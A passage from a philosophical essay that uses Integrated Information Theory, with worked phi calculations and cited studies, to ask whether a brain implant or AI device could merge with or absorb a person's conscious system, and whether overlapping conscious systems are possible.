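The last step applies exclusion. The theory's stated justification for it is that "what exists is what exists the most", a principle examined in the section "Whether conscious systems can overlap".

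Something in the background can still strongly affect the conscious system. According to Tononi and Boly, the background includes the brain's blood supply, its arousal systems and the pathways that carry signals in from the senses. A device outside Ruth's complex could likewise change what she experiences from moment to moment, as her eyes do, without being part of the system that has the experience.

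### A calculation with two units

Suppose that a neuron and a chip are the only units, and that each is either on or off. At every step, the chip copies the neuron's last state with a probability of 0.9, and the neuron copies the chip's with a probability of 0.6. (These figures are invented, and 0.5 would mean no influence.) Both units are on now.

The effect they most strongly specify is that both will be on at the next step. Its probability, p, is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.25 by chance. If q is the probability of the same effect after a cut, the loss is

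loss = p × log₂(p / q)

or zero if the cut makes the effect more likely. When a cut blocks a signal, the unit that would have received it behaves like a tossed coin. There are three possible cuts:

- Blocking the neuron's signal to the chip gives q = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and a loss of 0.46.
- Blocking the chip's signal to the neuron gives q = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and a loss of 0.14.
- Blocking both gives q = 0.25 and a loss of 0.60, or 0.30 per connection.

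The weakest point is the chip's influence on the neuron, so φ is 0.14. The full calculation also measures the loss on the cause side and takes the smaller figure, but here the two are equal.

Improving the stronger direction barely raises φ, which would reach only 0.16 even if the chip copied the neuron perfectly. If the chip had no influence on the neuron, φ would be zero however well the chip read it. So the read-only device that Altman said he might want could not form a complex with his brain. Adding a screen and his eyes to the set would close the loop, but only through another weak connection.

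Larger systems need one adjustment. Cutting a network in half severs far more connections than snipping off a single unit, so a comparison of raw losses would tend to pick out single units as the weak points. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each loss by N, the greatest loss that the same cut could cause in any network of that size. N equals the number of possible connections that the cut crosses, with each direction counted separately. The weakest point is the cut with the smallest ratio, but φ is the undivided loss at that cut:

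φ(S) = loss(θ′), where θ′ is the cut with the smallest loss(θ) / N(θ)

The first complex, S*, is the set with the highest φ among all the sets S that one can form from the available units U:

S* = argmax φ(S), for S ⊆ U

If overlapping sets tie exactly for the highest φ, the procedure skips them and selects the untied set with the next highest φ. So if Ruth's cortex and the composite tied exactly, neither would be the subject. This result is odd, but an exact tie is unlikely in anything as irregular as a brain.

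### What a weak link does to the composite

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, calculated φ for three networks of four units each. The first was a symmetrical ring with no obvious weak point, and its φ was 0.34. The second consisted of two strongly connected pairs with weak connections between them, rather like a brain and a device joined by a poor interface. The cut fell between the pairs, and φ was 0.15. In the third, three units were strongly connected to one another and more weakly connected to the fourth. The cut separated the fourth unit from the rest, and φ was only 0.06.

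Ruth's composite would have the same problem if the interface were its weakest point. Making the device larger would not help. Suppose that her cortex and the device have 1,000 units each, and that cutting the link between them causes a loss of 50. A two-way cut there crosses 2 million possible connections. If engineers make the device ten times larger without changing the link, the cut crosses 20 million. The ratio of loss to possible connections falls to a tenth, so the link is even more clearly the weak point, and φ is still at most 50. If the extra units are noisy, φ falls, because p in the formula falls. In another of Marshall and colleagues' networks, making one unit in four unreliable roughly halved the causal power that the network had before any cut, from 4 to 1.95.

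By the same reasoning, IIT does not count a nation as a conscious system in place of its citizens. People influence one another through speech and gesture, which connect them much more weakly than the parts of a single brain are connected. Using an earlier version of the theory, Tononi and Koch (2015) concluded in *Consciousness* that groups of individuals are not conscious. For the same reason, IIT implies that Ruth remains a separate conscious subject when she types questions to a chatbot.

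She would also remain a conscious subject alongside a far more integrated device, provided that the two remained separate systems. Marshall and colleagues built an eight-unit network that divided into three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φ = 0.49), a ring of five (0.12), and a pair (0.06). The single unit had by far the highest φ, but it didn't prevent the others from being complexes because it shared no units with them. Adding any of the three outside units to the ring created a new weak point and lowered the ring's φ.

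But the composite has to have a higher φ than Ruth's brain alone, and her brain's φ also depends on its weakest point. Even if the interface is the composite's weakest point, the composite can have the higher φ if Ruth's brain is easier to divide at its own weakest point than the composite is at the interface.

### Three outcomes from the same coupling

According to IIT, the conscious system in Ruth's head before the operation was probably only part of her brain. Tononi and Boly conjecture that the main complex in a human brain lies mostly in the back and central parts of the cortex, where dense, overlapping connections leave few weak points. They exclude the cerebellum, which has four times as many neurons as the cortex but consists of largely independent modules. They also exclude many prefrontal areas, a prediction they admit is controversial. The relevant comparison is therefore between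 that complex and any set that overlaps it.

Suppose Ruth's complex consists of a left half and a right half, and completely severing the device from it always produces a loss of 6. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the losses from cuts add up, and ignore the division by N. The device scores 4 by itself, and each half of the complex scores less alone than the two do together. All these numbers are invented. Even with the coupling fixed, the result depends on how strongly the two halves are connected to each other and on where the device's connections go.

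| Arrangement | φ of both halves | φ of the device | φ of the device and left half | φ of the composite | Conscious systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly joined halves, device connected equally to both | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Ruth's cortex and the device, separately |
| Loosely joined halves, device connected equally to both | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | The composite |
| Loosely joined halves, device connected only to the left | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | The device with the left half; perhaps also the right half by itself |

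When the two halves of Ruth's cortex are strongly integrated, separating them loses 9 units of integrated information, while cutting off the device loses only 6. The cortex is therefore more integrated than the composite, so it is the complex and Ruth remains a subject. The device can be a complex too, because it doesn't overlap her cortex.

If the halves of her cortex are loosely joined, the cut that separates them in the cortex alone has a value of 5. In the composite, separating the same halves has a value of 5 + 3 = 8, because the device has to fall on one side or the other, which severs half its connections as well. The device in effect strengthens her brain at its weakest point. The lowest-value cut is now the one through the interface, at 6, so the composite scores higher than her cortex.

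If all the device's connections go to the left half, separating the right half from everything else still gives a value of 5, which is the composite's score. The device and the left half together score 6, which is higher, so under the theory they form a conscious system. The right half is no longer part of the system it used to belong to, and if it has any φ of its own, it may become a second subject in the same head.

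IIT supports premise 3 only for some arrangements of brain and device, because the composite is not always the system that IIT identifies as conscious. The argument also covers only two candidates, while IIT's procedure compares every possible set. Knowing exactly how much influence passes between Ruth and her device would not be enough to determine which system is conscious.

Albantakis and colleagues found the same three patterns in calculations on networks of six units. The networks had the same units on and off but different connections. Three strongly connected pairs with weak links between them formed three complexes. A lattice with dense and varied cross-connections formed a single complex of all six units. In a slightly different lattice, four of the units scored 0.27 while the full six scored 0.15, so the four excluded the full six, and the remaining two formed a minor complex. None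 of these networks is a model of a brain with an implant, but the last one shows that a system can behave as a well-integrated whole when seen from outside and still not be the conscious system, because something inside it is slightly more integrated.

### φ and Φ

IIT uses the capital letter Φ for a different quantity. φ determines which set of units is conscious, while Φ measures how much consciousness that set has. To find Φ, one takes each subset of units in the complex and works out its own irreducible causes and effects, which IIT calls *distinctions*. One then works out how the distinctions overlap, which gives the *relations* between them. Each distinction and each relation has its own φ value, and Φ is the sum:

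Φ = Σφ(distinctions) + Σφ(relations)

According to IIT, the structure that the distinctions and relations form is identical to the experience, down to the way a colour looks.

Two systems can have the same φ but very different Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small circuits that behave identically. Each could run a tollbooth by counting eight coins and then opening the gate. Two of them have a φ of 2, but one of these has a Φ of 21.01 and the other only 3.64. The third circuit has a φ of zero and breaks up into three tiny complexes. If IIT is right, this is another reason why we can't infer anything about Ruth's consciousness from her normal behaviour.

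Because φ alone determines which system is conscious, a system with less consciousness (a lower Φ) can exclude one with more. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, form a complex with a φ of 1.74, but their Φ is only 7.65 because the ring supports so few distinctions. The dense six-unit lattice has a Φ of 11,452. If the composite had a slightly higher φ than Ruth's cortex but a much lower Φ, a much poorer experience would replace hers.

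The theory also distinguishes a silent device from a disabled one. In a network of five units, all five stayed in the complex when one was off, because that unit could still have turned on and affected the others. When the researchers locked it in the off position, the complex shrank to four units and Φ dropped from 22.26 to 3.35. So if the composite had become the conscious system, the device could stay part of it while idle for a time. Disabling the device would remove it at once, and Ruth's cortex might then be a complex by itself again.

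### Koch's prediction about joined brains

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has long worked on IIT with Tononi, applies the exclusion principle to two people whose brains are linked. In a debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, quoted in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025), he imagined running 200 million fibres, a number chosen for the sake of argument, from his own brain to Egnor's. At first he would still be Christof but would see what Egnor saw, as if through augmented-reality glasses. Past some number of fibres, both men would abruptly disappear, and a single mind with four hemispheres, two mouths and four arms would take their place.

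Koch's 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, as quoted by GeekWire, says that the two people whose brains are joined "cease to exist", and that their death coincides with the birth of an "über-mind". In organism.earth's 2025 interview *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, Koch said that for this to happen, the integrated information of the joined brains must exceed that of each brain by itself. He called this measure Phi, but the relevant quantity in IIT 4.0 is lowercase φ.

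His condition sets no single number of fibres for everyone, because the threshold depends on how integrated each brain already is and on where the fibres go. It is also incomplete, because the joined brains must have more integrated information than every other set that overlaps with them. If all 200 million fibres ran between the two men's visual areas, the conscious system might consist of those areas alone, excluding the rest of both brains, rather than being Koch's four-hemisphere mind.

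He has a better reason to speak of death here than he would in Ruth's case, because two people merge into one subject. If Koch had grown into the new subject, Egnor would have an equal claim to have done so, but two different people can't both be that subject. The natural conclusion is that neither survives. Ruth has no such rival if her device was never conscious. If the composite has the most integrated information, the calculation doesn't settle whether she has grown into it or been absorbed by it.

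Koch doesn't expect linking a brain to a computer to have the same result. He told GeekWire that it would be like having a search engine in your head. He thinks ordinary computers have very little causal power over themselves, a claim discussed in "Which devices could join the brain's conscious system". The section "Slowly strengthening the link to a complete AI system" covers how a merger would unfold as the coupling increased and whether it would really be abrupt.

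### Why nobody can calculate φ for a brain

The eight-unit network that Marshall and colleagues analysed contains 255 candidate sets, and each set of more than one unit has its own list of possible cuts. Each extra unit roughly doubles the number of sets. The table of probabilities also needs a row for every possible state of the network. A network of 300 units that can each be on or off has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

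No one knows whether neurons are the right units, either. The procedure requires searching every scale, from proteins to large groups of neurons, and every time step for the combination with the highest φ. Tononi and Boly mention columns of neurons that update about every 30 milliseconds as one possibility. The same set of cells could have a different φ at another scale, so the choice of units could change which system counts as conscious.

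Nobody can therefore calculate φ for Ruth's cortex or for the composite, so the invented numbers in the table above can't be replaced with measured ones. Defenders of IIT instead examine anatomy for dense connections that would raise φ and weak points that would lower it, as they do when they exclude the cerebellum. This could show that a device connected to Ruth's brain by a few thin wires is very unlikely to join her complex. It would help much less when a small difference in φ decides which system is conscious.

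The perturbational complexity index is the closest thing to a measurement of integrated information. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record how complex the electrical response is. The index is high when people are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep or dreamless anaesthesia, but Tononi and Boly call it only a "crude proxy" for the brain's capacity for integrated information. It also doesn't locate the borders of a complex, so a high reading from Ruth's cortex would be expected whether her cortex were conscious by itself or had become part of a larger conscious system.

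## Which devices could join the brain's conscious system

Nobody can calculate φ for a brain, but we can still estimate whether an implant would join the conscious system under IIT. We can compare it with the many structures in the head that exchange signals with that system but, according to the theory, stay outside it. If an implant connects to Ruth's cortex the way her retina does, her brain can use it, but it stays outside the conscious system and she remains a subject. To join the system, the implant would have to connect to her cortex much as cortical areas connect to one another.

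### Parts of the brain that IIT leaves out

The retina largely determines what people see, but they can have visual experiences without it. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi points out that people who go blind as adults through retinal damage still have vivid visual images and dreams. Consciousness does not seem to require motor pathways either, since people with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious although they can do little more than look upwards. Patients who lose nearly all of the cerebellum slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but Tononi and Koch note that they do not complain of any loss of consciousness.

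Under IIT, the retina is outside the conscious system because it affects the cortex only through the cells where its signals arrive. Given what those cells are doing, the earlier stages of the pathway make no further difference to the rest of the cortex. Adding those stages to the system would create a weak point and contribute almost nothing.

Some pathways leave the cortex and come back to it, and IIT excludes many of these from the conscious system too. Signals run from the cortex to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and return through the thalamus to near where they started. Many such loops run side by side with little contact between them. Tononi suggests that loops like these take over practised routines. Someone learning a task is conscious of every detail, but with enough practice she does it faster and notices less of what she is doing.

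He tested these explanations on small simulated networks in which each unit could stand for a group of neurons. For each network he calculated a quantity he then called Φ, which corresponds roughly to φ in the current theory. He used random noise to find a set's weakest division, as the current procedure does, but he measured how much information about the noise in one part reached the other and added the figures for the two directions.

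| Network | Highest Φ of any complex in it (bits) | Φ of the whole network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Three modules of eight units with minimal connections between them, like the cerebellum | 20 (each module) | 5 |
| Eight cortex-like units, plus one unit that sends signals to all of them | 61 | 10 |
| A cortex-like network, plus three incoming chains of units | 61 | 10 |
| A cortex-like network, plus three outgoing chains | 61 | 10 |
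| A cortex-like network, plus three chains that leave it and return | 63 | 10 |
| Two cortex-like halves of eight units, connected in both directions, plus one unit that sends signals to both | 72 | 10 |

The only unit that sends signals to all eight others is modelled on the brainstem's arousal system. Its connections are widespread and effective, but it remains outside the conscious system. So an implant could reach every part of Ruth's cortex without joining her conscious system.

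The two halves in the last row do join, forming one complex with a Φ of 72. When Tononi cut the connections between them, each half became its own complex with a Φ of 61. In another network, he connected a "visual" module and an "auditory" module to a central module but not to each other. All 12 units formed one complex with a Φ of 61. By the same reasoning, a device could join Ruth's conscious system without connecting to every area of her cortex, provided it had strong two-way connections to a well-connected area. When Tononi deactivated the auditory module, the complex shrank to the other eight units, and Φ fell only to 57. A device that had joined Ruth's conscious system could presumably drop out with as little effect on how conscious she was.

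Φ also depends on how a network is organised internally. Eight units reached 74 bits when Tononi optimised their connections, but only 20 when he spread the same amount of connection evenly, so that no unit had a distinctive role. A device made of thousands of identical parts that all did the same thing would therefore add little, however well engineers connected it.

These figures don't carry over directly to IIT 4.0, because the 2004 version of the theory had no full exclusion principle. A set was ruled out if a larger set containing it had a higher Φ, but not if a smaller set inside it did. The whole networks in the last column therefore counted as complexes too, and Ruth's cortex could have been a rich subject inside a much dimmer one. Under IIT 4.0, the dimmer one would not count as a subject.

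### Decoders and stimulators

A one-way decoder, such as an implant that moves a cursor, works like one of Tononi's outgoing chains. Under his 2004 measure, the cortex and its outgoing chains still scored 10 bits together, because he added the values for the two directions. Under the current measure, a set that includes a read-only device has a φ of zero, as in the earlier example of the neuron and the chip, no matter how well the device reads the brain.

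A two-way stimulator passes this first test. For example, a device might detect the start of a seizure in one patch of cortex and send a pulse to the same patch to stop it. The device and the patch affect each other, so together they can have some φ. But the device resembles the loops through the basal ganglia, which leave the cortex and return to it nearby. Cutting it off would change the combined set of cortex and device very little, so IIT implies that it almost certainly stays outside Ruth's conscious system. Adding channels matters only if it makes the device hard to cut off. A hundred separate loops, each serving its own patch of cortex, would not do this, because each loop could still be cut off easily.

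A device outside the system might still affect how conscious she is. In Tononi's simulation, the loops raised the Φ of the cortex-like network from 61 to 63 by giving its units extra routes to influence one another. The current procedure calculates a set's effects with everything outside the set held fixed, so an excluded loop can't provide extra routes in that way. The loop could still raise or lower φ by changing the conditions in which the neurons work.

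Strong stimulation carries a different danger. Tononi describes a brain whose synapses are blocked while electrodes make every neuron fire exactly as the neurons in your brain do. He concludes that this brain would be unconscious, because its neurons no longer affect one another. If a stimulator controlled Ruth's neurons so completely that they stopped responding to their neighbours, IIT implies that she would cease to be a subject. No larger subject would replace her, so this would be neither absorption nor growth. Her body might go on behaving normally if the device produced the right pattern of firing.

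### An AI running on a conventional computer

The companies that talk about merging mostly mean AI that runs on ordinary digital hardware. In Tononi and Koch's view, even a computer that simulated every synapse of a human brain would not have that brain's consciousness, just as a computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. The computer is a real physical object with causal powers of its own, but they suspect it would divide into many tiny complexes. They attribute this to the wiring of digital circuits, in which each component receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few.

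Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for a specific machine. The group, which includes Koch and Tononi, began with a target system of four simple units, each on or off. They then designed a basic stored-program computer, meaning one that keeps its instructions in memory, to simulate the target. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarise how it works:

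1. Four data registers hold the simulated states of the four target units.
2. Other registers hold the target's rules, which give the next state for each present state.
3. A component called a multiplexer uses the present state to pick out the right next state.
4. Buffers store the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer has 117 units and needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target. It simulates the target's exact sequence of states, so the two are functionally equivalent. The target's four units form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

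The researchers replaced the target with another four-unit system that followed different rules and had a very different causal structure. The computer simulated the new target just as accurately, but the computer's own causal structure hardly changed. *Only what exists can cause*, a 2022 paper on free will by proponents of the same theory, describes such a computer as "dust", with small complexes, unrelated to what it is simulating, in parts such as the clock and the memory registers.

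The example concerns a computer by itself, and its low φ does not settle what happens when engineers connect it to a brain. The last section described how two loosely joined halves of a cortex could gain φ from a device linked to both. But a conventional computer is hard to include because of its clock, which paces the other components and, in an ordinary design, receives no signals back from them. Blocking signals to the clock therefore changes nothing, so any set that contains the clock and the parts it drives has a φ of zero. If Ruth's cortex were added to the set, φ would stay at zero, even with millions of fibres between her cortex and the computer, unless the clock itself responded to something in the set.

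This excludes the composite of Ruth's brain and the entire computer, but leaves some smaller sets possible, such as her cortex and a few circuits beside the interface. Those circuits could join her conscious system if they and her neurons affected each other in sufficiently varied ways. She would then gain at most a little hardware, and the AI's processors and memory would remain outside the system.

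Timing is another obstacle. Tononi expects a brain's φ to peak over time steps of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Within a tenth of a millisecond, he notes, stimulating one half of the brain would have no effect on the other half. Tononi and Koch expect a computer's small complexes to exist at its clock speed, which is far faster. A complex containing both neurons and transistors would need a time step over which each affects the other.

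IIT allows transistors to be grouped into larger and slower units, but only if each unit is sufficiently integrated. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's parts still doesn't reproduce the target's causal structure, partly because the groups that qualify don't match the computer's functions and partly because its signals must still pass through bottlenecks. Tiny Blue Dot's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, a project page for the research, makes the broader claim that the result holds however one groups the gates in space and time.

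The calculation covers one very simple machine. Marshall and colleagues argue that the same design could grow to any size and simulate any system, and would still have the features that fragment it. AI systems run mainly on chips with thousands of processors working in parallel, which the example doesn't model. Those chips still rely on clocks and shared memory, so IIT probably gives the same result for them, but this is an inference from their design.

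### A reply about what counts as a unit

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) accept that consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, but dispute how IIT identifies that organisation in a computer. They object that Findlay and colleagues start from logic gates, a choice that comes from an engineer's view of the machine, when the theory is supposed to describe the system from its own perspective. The right units might be combinations of hardware variables, such as weighted mixtures of many of them, and IIT could in principle be applied to those.

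The checks on larger groupings only partly answer this objection, because grouping gates into blocks differs from mixing variables spread across the whole machine. But Kanai and Ma do not identify a set of units for which the computer's φ is high. They leave open which units are the right ones, so their argument shows a gap in the case against computer consciousness without showing that any computer qualifies as conscious.

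They also question IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one scale, and prefer to allow consciousness at several scales at once. A simulated mind could then be conscious at the level of its software, whatever the properties of its transistors. This would widen the threat to Ruth, because a conventional AI might become part of a conscious system with her brain. It would also weaken the threat, because a subject at one scale would no longer automatically exclude a subject at another.

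*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), which defends IIT's use of small examples, argues that more sophisticated AI won't resolve the dispute and that the better theory will be the one that better explains human consciousness. That seems right, and it limits what the 117-unit computer can prove. The computer's φ of zero follows from IIT's definitions, so the example shows what IIT implies about computers but gives someone who rejects the theory no independent reason to think that computers are unconscious.

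### Neuromorphic chips and living neurons

IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do*, a 2021 statement of the theory's position, says that an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met IIT's conditions and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. Neuromorphic chips are the most likely candidates. They imitate nervous systems with many small processing elements that work in parallel, communicate in brief signals, as neurons do when they fire, and adjust their own connections. GeekWire reports that Koch cited IBM's TrueNorth project as an example of hardware that could reopen the question of machine consciousness.

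Under IIT, a chip called "neuromorphic" is brain-like in the relevant sense only if its physical circuits resemble the brain's. If one circuit takes turns computing what each of a thousand artificial neurons should do next, the neurons exist only in the chip's memory, and IIT would treat the chip much like an ordinary processor. If each artificial neuron is a separate circuit with its own connections to many others, the chip might have a high φ.

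In 2025 Marshall and colleagues set out a plan to calculate φ for a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system. They say the computer might have almost no causal structure of its own, a rich one unrelated to what it simulates, or a rich one that matches it. The calculation is harder than for a conventional computer, because a conventional computer's bottlenecks keep φ low and also allow shortcuts in calculating it.

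To join Ruth's cortex in a single conscious system, even a highly integrated chip would need two-way connections with it at many points, responses that varied with what the neurons were doing, and a pace close to theirs. Without these, the chip could be a complex of its own, and Ruth would remain a separate subject beside it. With them, the chip and cortex together could have a higher φ than her cortex alone, as Tononi's two joined halves had a higher Φ than either half. So the hardware that could most easily absorb her is also the most likely to be conscious before the operation.

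An interface could also carry living neurons that grow connections into the cortex. Living cells have no special status under IIT, but these neurons would have the relevant properties, since they work at the same pace as Ruth's own and each can form many connections. If they grew connections in both directions, they could join her conscious system much as new cortical cells would. Neurons that only sent signals in would be another input pathway, like the optic nerve.

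Grafted neurons might become part of Ruth's conscious system while the AI connected to them stayed outside it. Electronics would still have to read from the neurons and stimulate them, so growing tissue into the cortex only moves the weak point from the edge of the brain to the edge of the graft.

A large graft could have experiences of its own before it joined the brain's conscious system. Koch told GeekWire that a clump of lab-grown human brain cells might one day have an undifferentiated feeling, perhaps of spatial extent, although nothing like the consciousness of a two-year-old. Under IIT's exclusion principle, that separate experience would end if the graft became part of a larger conscious system.

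### Capability and the search engine in the head

Differences in structure explain why Koch compares a linked computer to having a search engine in one's head but thinks that two linked brains could merge into one mind. Both brains consist of densely connected neurons, so enough fibres between them could create a whole that is hard to divide anywhere. A conventional computer would still be easy to divide at many points, however many fibres linked it to the brain. Koch told GeekWire that even the most advanced AI lacks the relevant causal power because its circuits are arranged linearly, and that a machine announcing its own consciousness would be "the ultimate deepfake".

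If IIT is correct, the AI's capability does not determine the risk to Ruth. Albantakis and colleagues say that computers with artificial general intelligence could in principle perform every function that conscious humans perform, without experiencing anything like what we do. Connecting her to such a system in a conventional data centre would threaten her separate consciousness no more than connecting her to a pocket calculator through the same interface, and installing a better model on the same computer would make almost no difference. A neuromorphic implant that could barely recognise a face might threaten her separate consciousness far more.

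This would disappoint anyone who hopes to share an AI's mind by merging with it. They could gain the AI's knowledge and think faster with its help, but the AI would be no more part of their consciousness than their retinas are.

### What changes if function decides

A functionalist would sort the devices by what they do for the brain. Functionalists can disagree about which functions matter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone can accept computational functionalism and still deny that digital AI can be conscious.

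Under global workspace theory, a conventional computer can become part of the conscious system by carrying some of the information broadcast between brain areas. According to *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it appears possible to build the theory's mechanisms for selecting and distributing information into conventional systems. Under the theory, a neuromorphic chip has no advantage over a conventional computer that does the same job.

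| Device linked to Ruth's cortex | IIT | Functionalism, using global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| One-way decoder | Outside | Outside; it only carries the brain's output |
| Two-way stimulator with a few local loops | Almost certainly outside | Outside unless it carries part of the broadcast |
| AI on a conventional computer | Outside as a whole, whatever the software | Inside if it carries part of the broadcast; otherwise at most a module that receives it |
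| Neuromorphic chip | Could join if its physical wiring and its links to the cortex are right | The same test as for a conventional computer |
| Living neurons | Could join, probably without the electronics behind them | The same test again |

Under functionalism, a device's capability isn't decisive either. A simple relay could be part of what makes Ruth conscious if her workspace depends on it, whereas a brilliant AI that only answers her questions is a source of information. Capability matters only if it leads engineers to give the AI more of the brain's work.

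Kanai and Ma add that matching inputs and outputs is not enough. A table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs could behave exactly like a piece of cortex, but it would lack internal processes, such as feedback or broadcasting, that are essential according to many theories. On their version of functionalism, a device qualifies only if its internal states affect one another in the right way when something disturbs them. This requirement is closer to IIT's than the word "functionalism" suggests, although it allows the relevant states to belong to software. Only the grafted neurons would qualify under biological naturalism, the view that consciousness requires a living substrate.

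The worry about merging with conventional AI therefore has to combine ideas from rival theories. IIT includes the exclusion principle in premise 2, but it also implies that the computer can't be part of the conscious system, so premise 1 fails under IIT. Functionalism can support premise 1 but, at least in the form of global workspace theory, doesn't support premise 2. Someone could consistently hold that function qualifies a system for consciousness and that no two qualifying systems can overlap, but she would need an argument for the second claim that doesn't depend on the rest of IIT.

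## Whether conscious systems can overlap

IIT's defenders argue that overlapping systems cannot both be conscious because experience has definite borders and extra subjects would be superfluous. Several critics find both reasons weak. They add that the ban on overlap oddly allows one of two physically identical brains to be conscious while the other is not. A newer argument against overlap doesn't depend on IIT, so a functionalist could use it to support premise 2.

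### Definite borders

IIT starts from features that its defenders think every possible experience must have, one of which is being definite. Tononi and Boly give the example of the visual field, which includes a left side and a right side but stops short of the back of your head. They argue that an exception is inconceivable, because an experience with less or more in it would just be a smaller or larger experience with its own border. They infer that the physical system that has the experience must also be definite, consisting of certain units and no others.

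To determine which units make up the conscious system, IIT relies on a further principle, that what exists is what exists the most. It uses φ to measure how far a set of units exists as one thing. Albantakis and colleagues reason that if one set exists as a conscious system because it has the highest φ, then by the same standard no set that overlaps it exists. IIT's defenders mean this literally. According to Tononi and Boly, the neurons in your complex "do not also exist as neurons" while you are conscious, and your body as a whole exists only for an observer. If the composite had the highest φ, Ruth's cortex would have the status her liver has now. A surgeon could see and touch it, but it would not exist for itself.

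In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) call exclusion a reasonable assumption but say that, unlike IIT's other starting points, it is not obvious from introspection.

One objection is that experience often seems indefinite. If you glance at a speckled hen, you see many specks but no particular number of them. Mørch suggests in her 2025 draft that IIT could reply that you are definitely having an experience, which represents an indefinite number of specks. She thinks the step from definite borders to a ban on overlap is the more serious problem, which the philosopher David Chalmers had also noticed. A border around a whole does not rule out another border around one of its parts. Wales has a definite border and lies inside the United Kingdom, which also has one. Similarly, Ruth's experience could include only the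 cup and the kettle, while the composite's experience had a wider but equally definite border.

The same gap appears in a 2016 example from Tononi and his colleagues. A pianist sees his hands on the keys and a blue book on the piano, and he does not also have a lesser, black-and-white experience of the same scene. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, replies that this describes one experiencer and assumes there are no others. Some smaller system in the pianist's head might be having the black-and-white experience. Each system would find only its own experiences when it looked inward, and would conclude that it was alone.

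Tononi has also pointed out that, however hard he tries, he cannot become conscious of what the language-processing modules in his brain are doing. Roelofs answers that Tononi's lack of access to these modules doesn't show that they are unconscious. Similarly, a person has no access to a neighbour's toothache, but the neighbour still feels it.

The principle about what exists most could fill the gap in the argument only if no more than one of several overlapping systems could be conscious, which is the point in dispute. Most physical properties are not restricted in this way. As Blackmon notes, a thing can have a temperature and a mass while its parts have their own.

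### Superfluous subjects

Tononi and Koch also appeal to Occam's razor, the rule against believing in more things than we need. They argue that once we accept that the most integrated system is conscious, other overlapping conscious systems would make no difference to anything.

Roelofs's point about tables, which cause nothing that their parts don't cause, also applies here. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary extra once we believe in its proton and electron. Mørch explains that Occam's razor works poorly in such cases because a part is not a separate addition to the whole that contains it, and a whole may be unable to exist without its parts. Ruth's cortex exists whether or not it has its own experiences.

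The razor could also favour keeping Ruth rather than the composite, because everybody already believed that she was conscious before the operation, and the composite is the proposed addition.

IIT's defenders have a further motive for denying that the parts exist. If neurons existed in their own right and produced all our behaviour, Tononi and Boly argue, consciousness would accompany their activity without affecting anything. *Only what exists can cause* uses this idea to defend free will, arguing that you, rather than your neurons, raise your hand. By the same reasoning, if the composite were the conscious system, it would be the composite that raised Ruth's hand. But this argument assumes that causes at different levels compete. Roelofs observes that he drinks his coffee out of a single mug and also out of trillions of atoms, and that neither description undermines the other. If he is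 right, the composite, Ruth and her neurons could all help raise the hand.

### Two identical brains

Philosophers call a property *intrinsic* if whether a thing has it doesn't depend on anything outside that thing. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, gives height as an example. Bringing a basketball team into the room doesn't change Ruth's height, but it can stop her being the tallest person there. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic too. Taking the oxygen out of the air would make Ruth unconscious, but only by affecting her brain. However, whether a system has more φ than any overlapping system depends partly on those other systems, just as being the tallest person in the room depends on who else is there. If being conscious means having more φ than any overlapping system, then consciousness is not intrinsic.

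Blackmon illustrates this with a pair of physical duplicates. To apply his argument to Ruth, suppose the composite has more φ than any system that overlaps it. IIT then implies that the composite is conscious and Ruth's cortex is not. A laboratory now builds an exact copy of her cortex in the same state. The copy receives the same signals as her cortex at the same moments, but from a recording. Nothing the copy sends back affects the machine that plays the recording. Because influence runs only one way, a set containing both the machine and the copy has a φ of zero. No larger system excludes the copy, so IIT implies that it is conscious.

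Ruth's cortex and the copy match cell for cell, receive the same signals, and will do the same things next. But only one of them has experiences, because they are wired to different things.

Blackmon argues that under IIT, a physical duplicate of a conscious system could actually exist without consciousness, whereas philosophers usually discuss such "zombies" as merely imaginable. Ruth's cortex would be an example. Self-knowledge would also become strange. If Ruth knows that IIT is true and that she is conscious, she can work out, without measuring anything, that no larger system containing her has a higher φ. She could apparently check that the engineers had not gone too far just by noticing the sound of the kettle. But if they had gone too far, her cortex would go through the same steps and wrongly reach the same conclusion.

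The change that ends a brain's consciousness could also happen far away from it. Mørch imagines ten brains connected in a grid, each linked to the same small number of neighbours. The grid starts with far less φ than any of the brains. According to IIT, the φ of a suitable grid rises as it gains members, so eventually, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid would have more φ than any of the brains. The new connection would be far from almost all of them and would have no effect on them, yet they would all lose consciousness at that instant. Tononi told Mørch that any noise in the connections would eventually stop φ from rising. She accepts that this might rule out such a grid of real brains, but thinks the same thing could still happen to simpler conscious systems with less φ.

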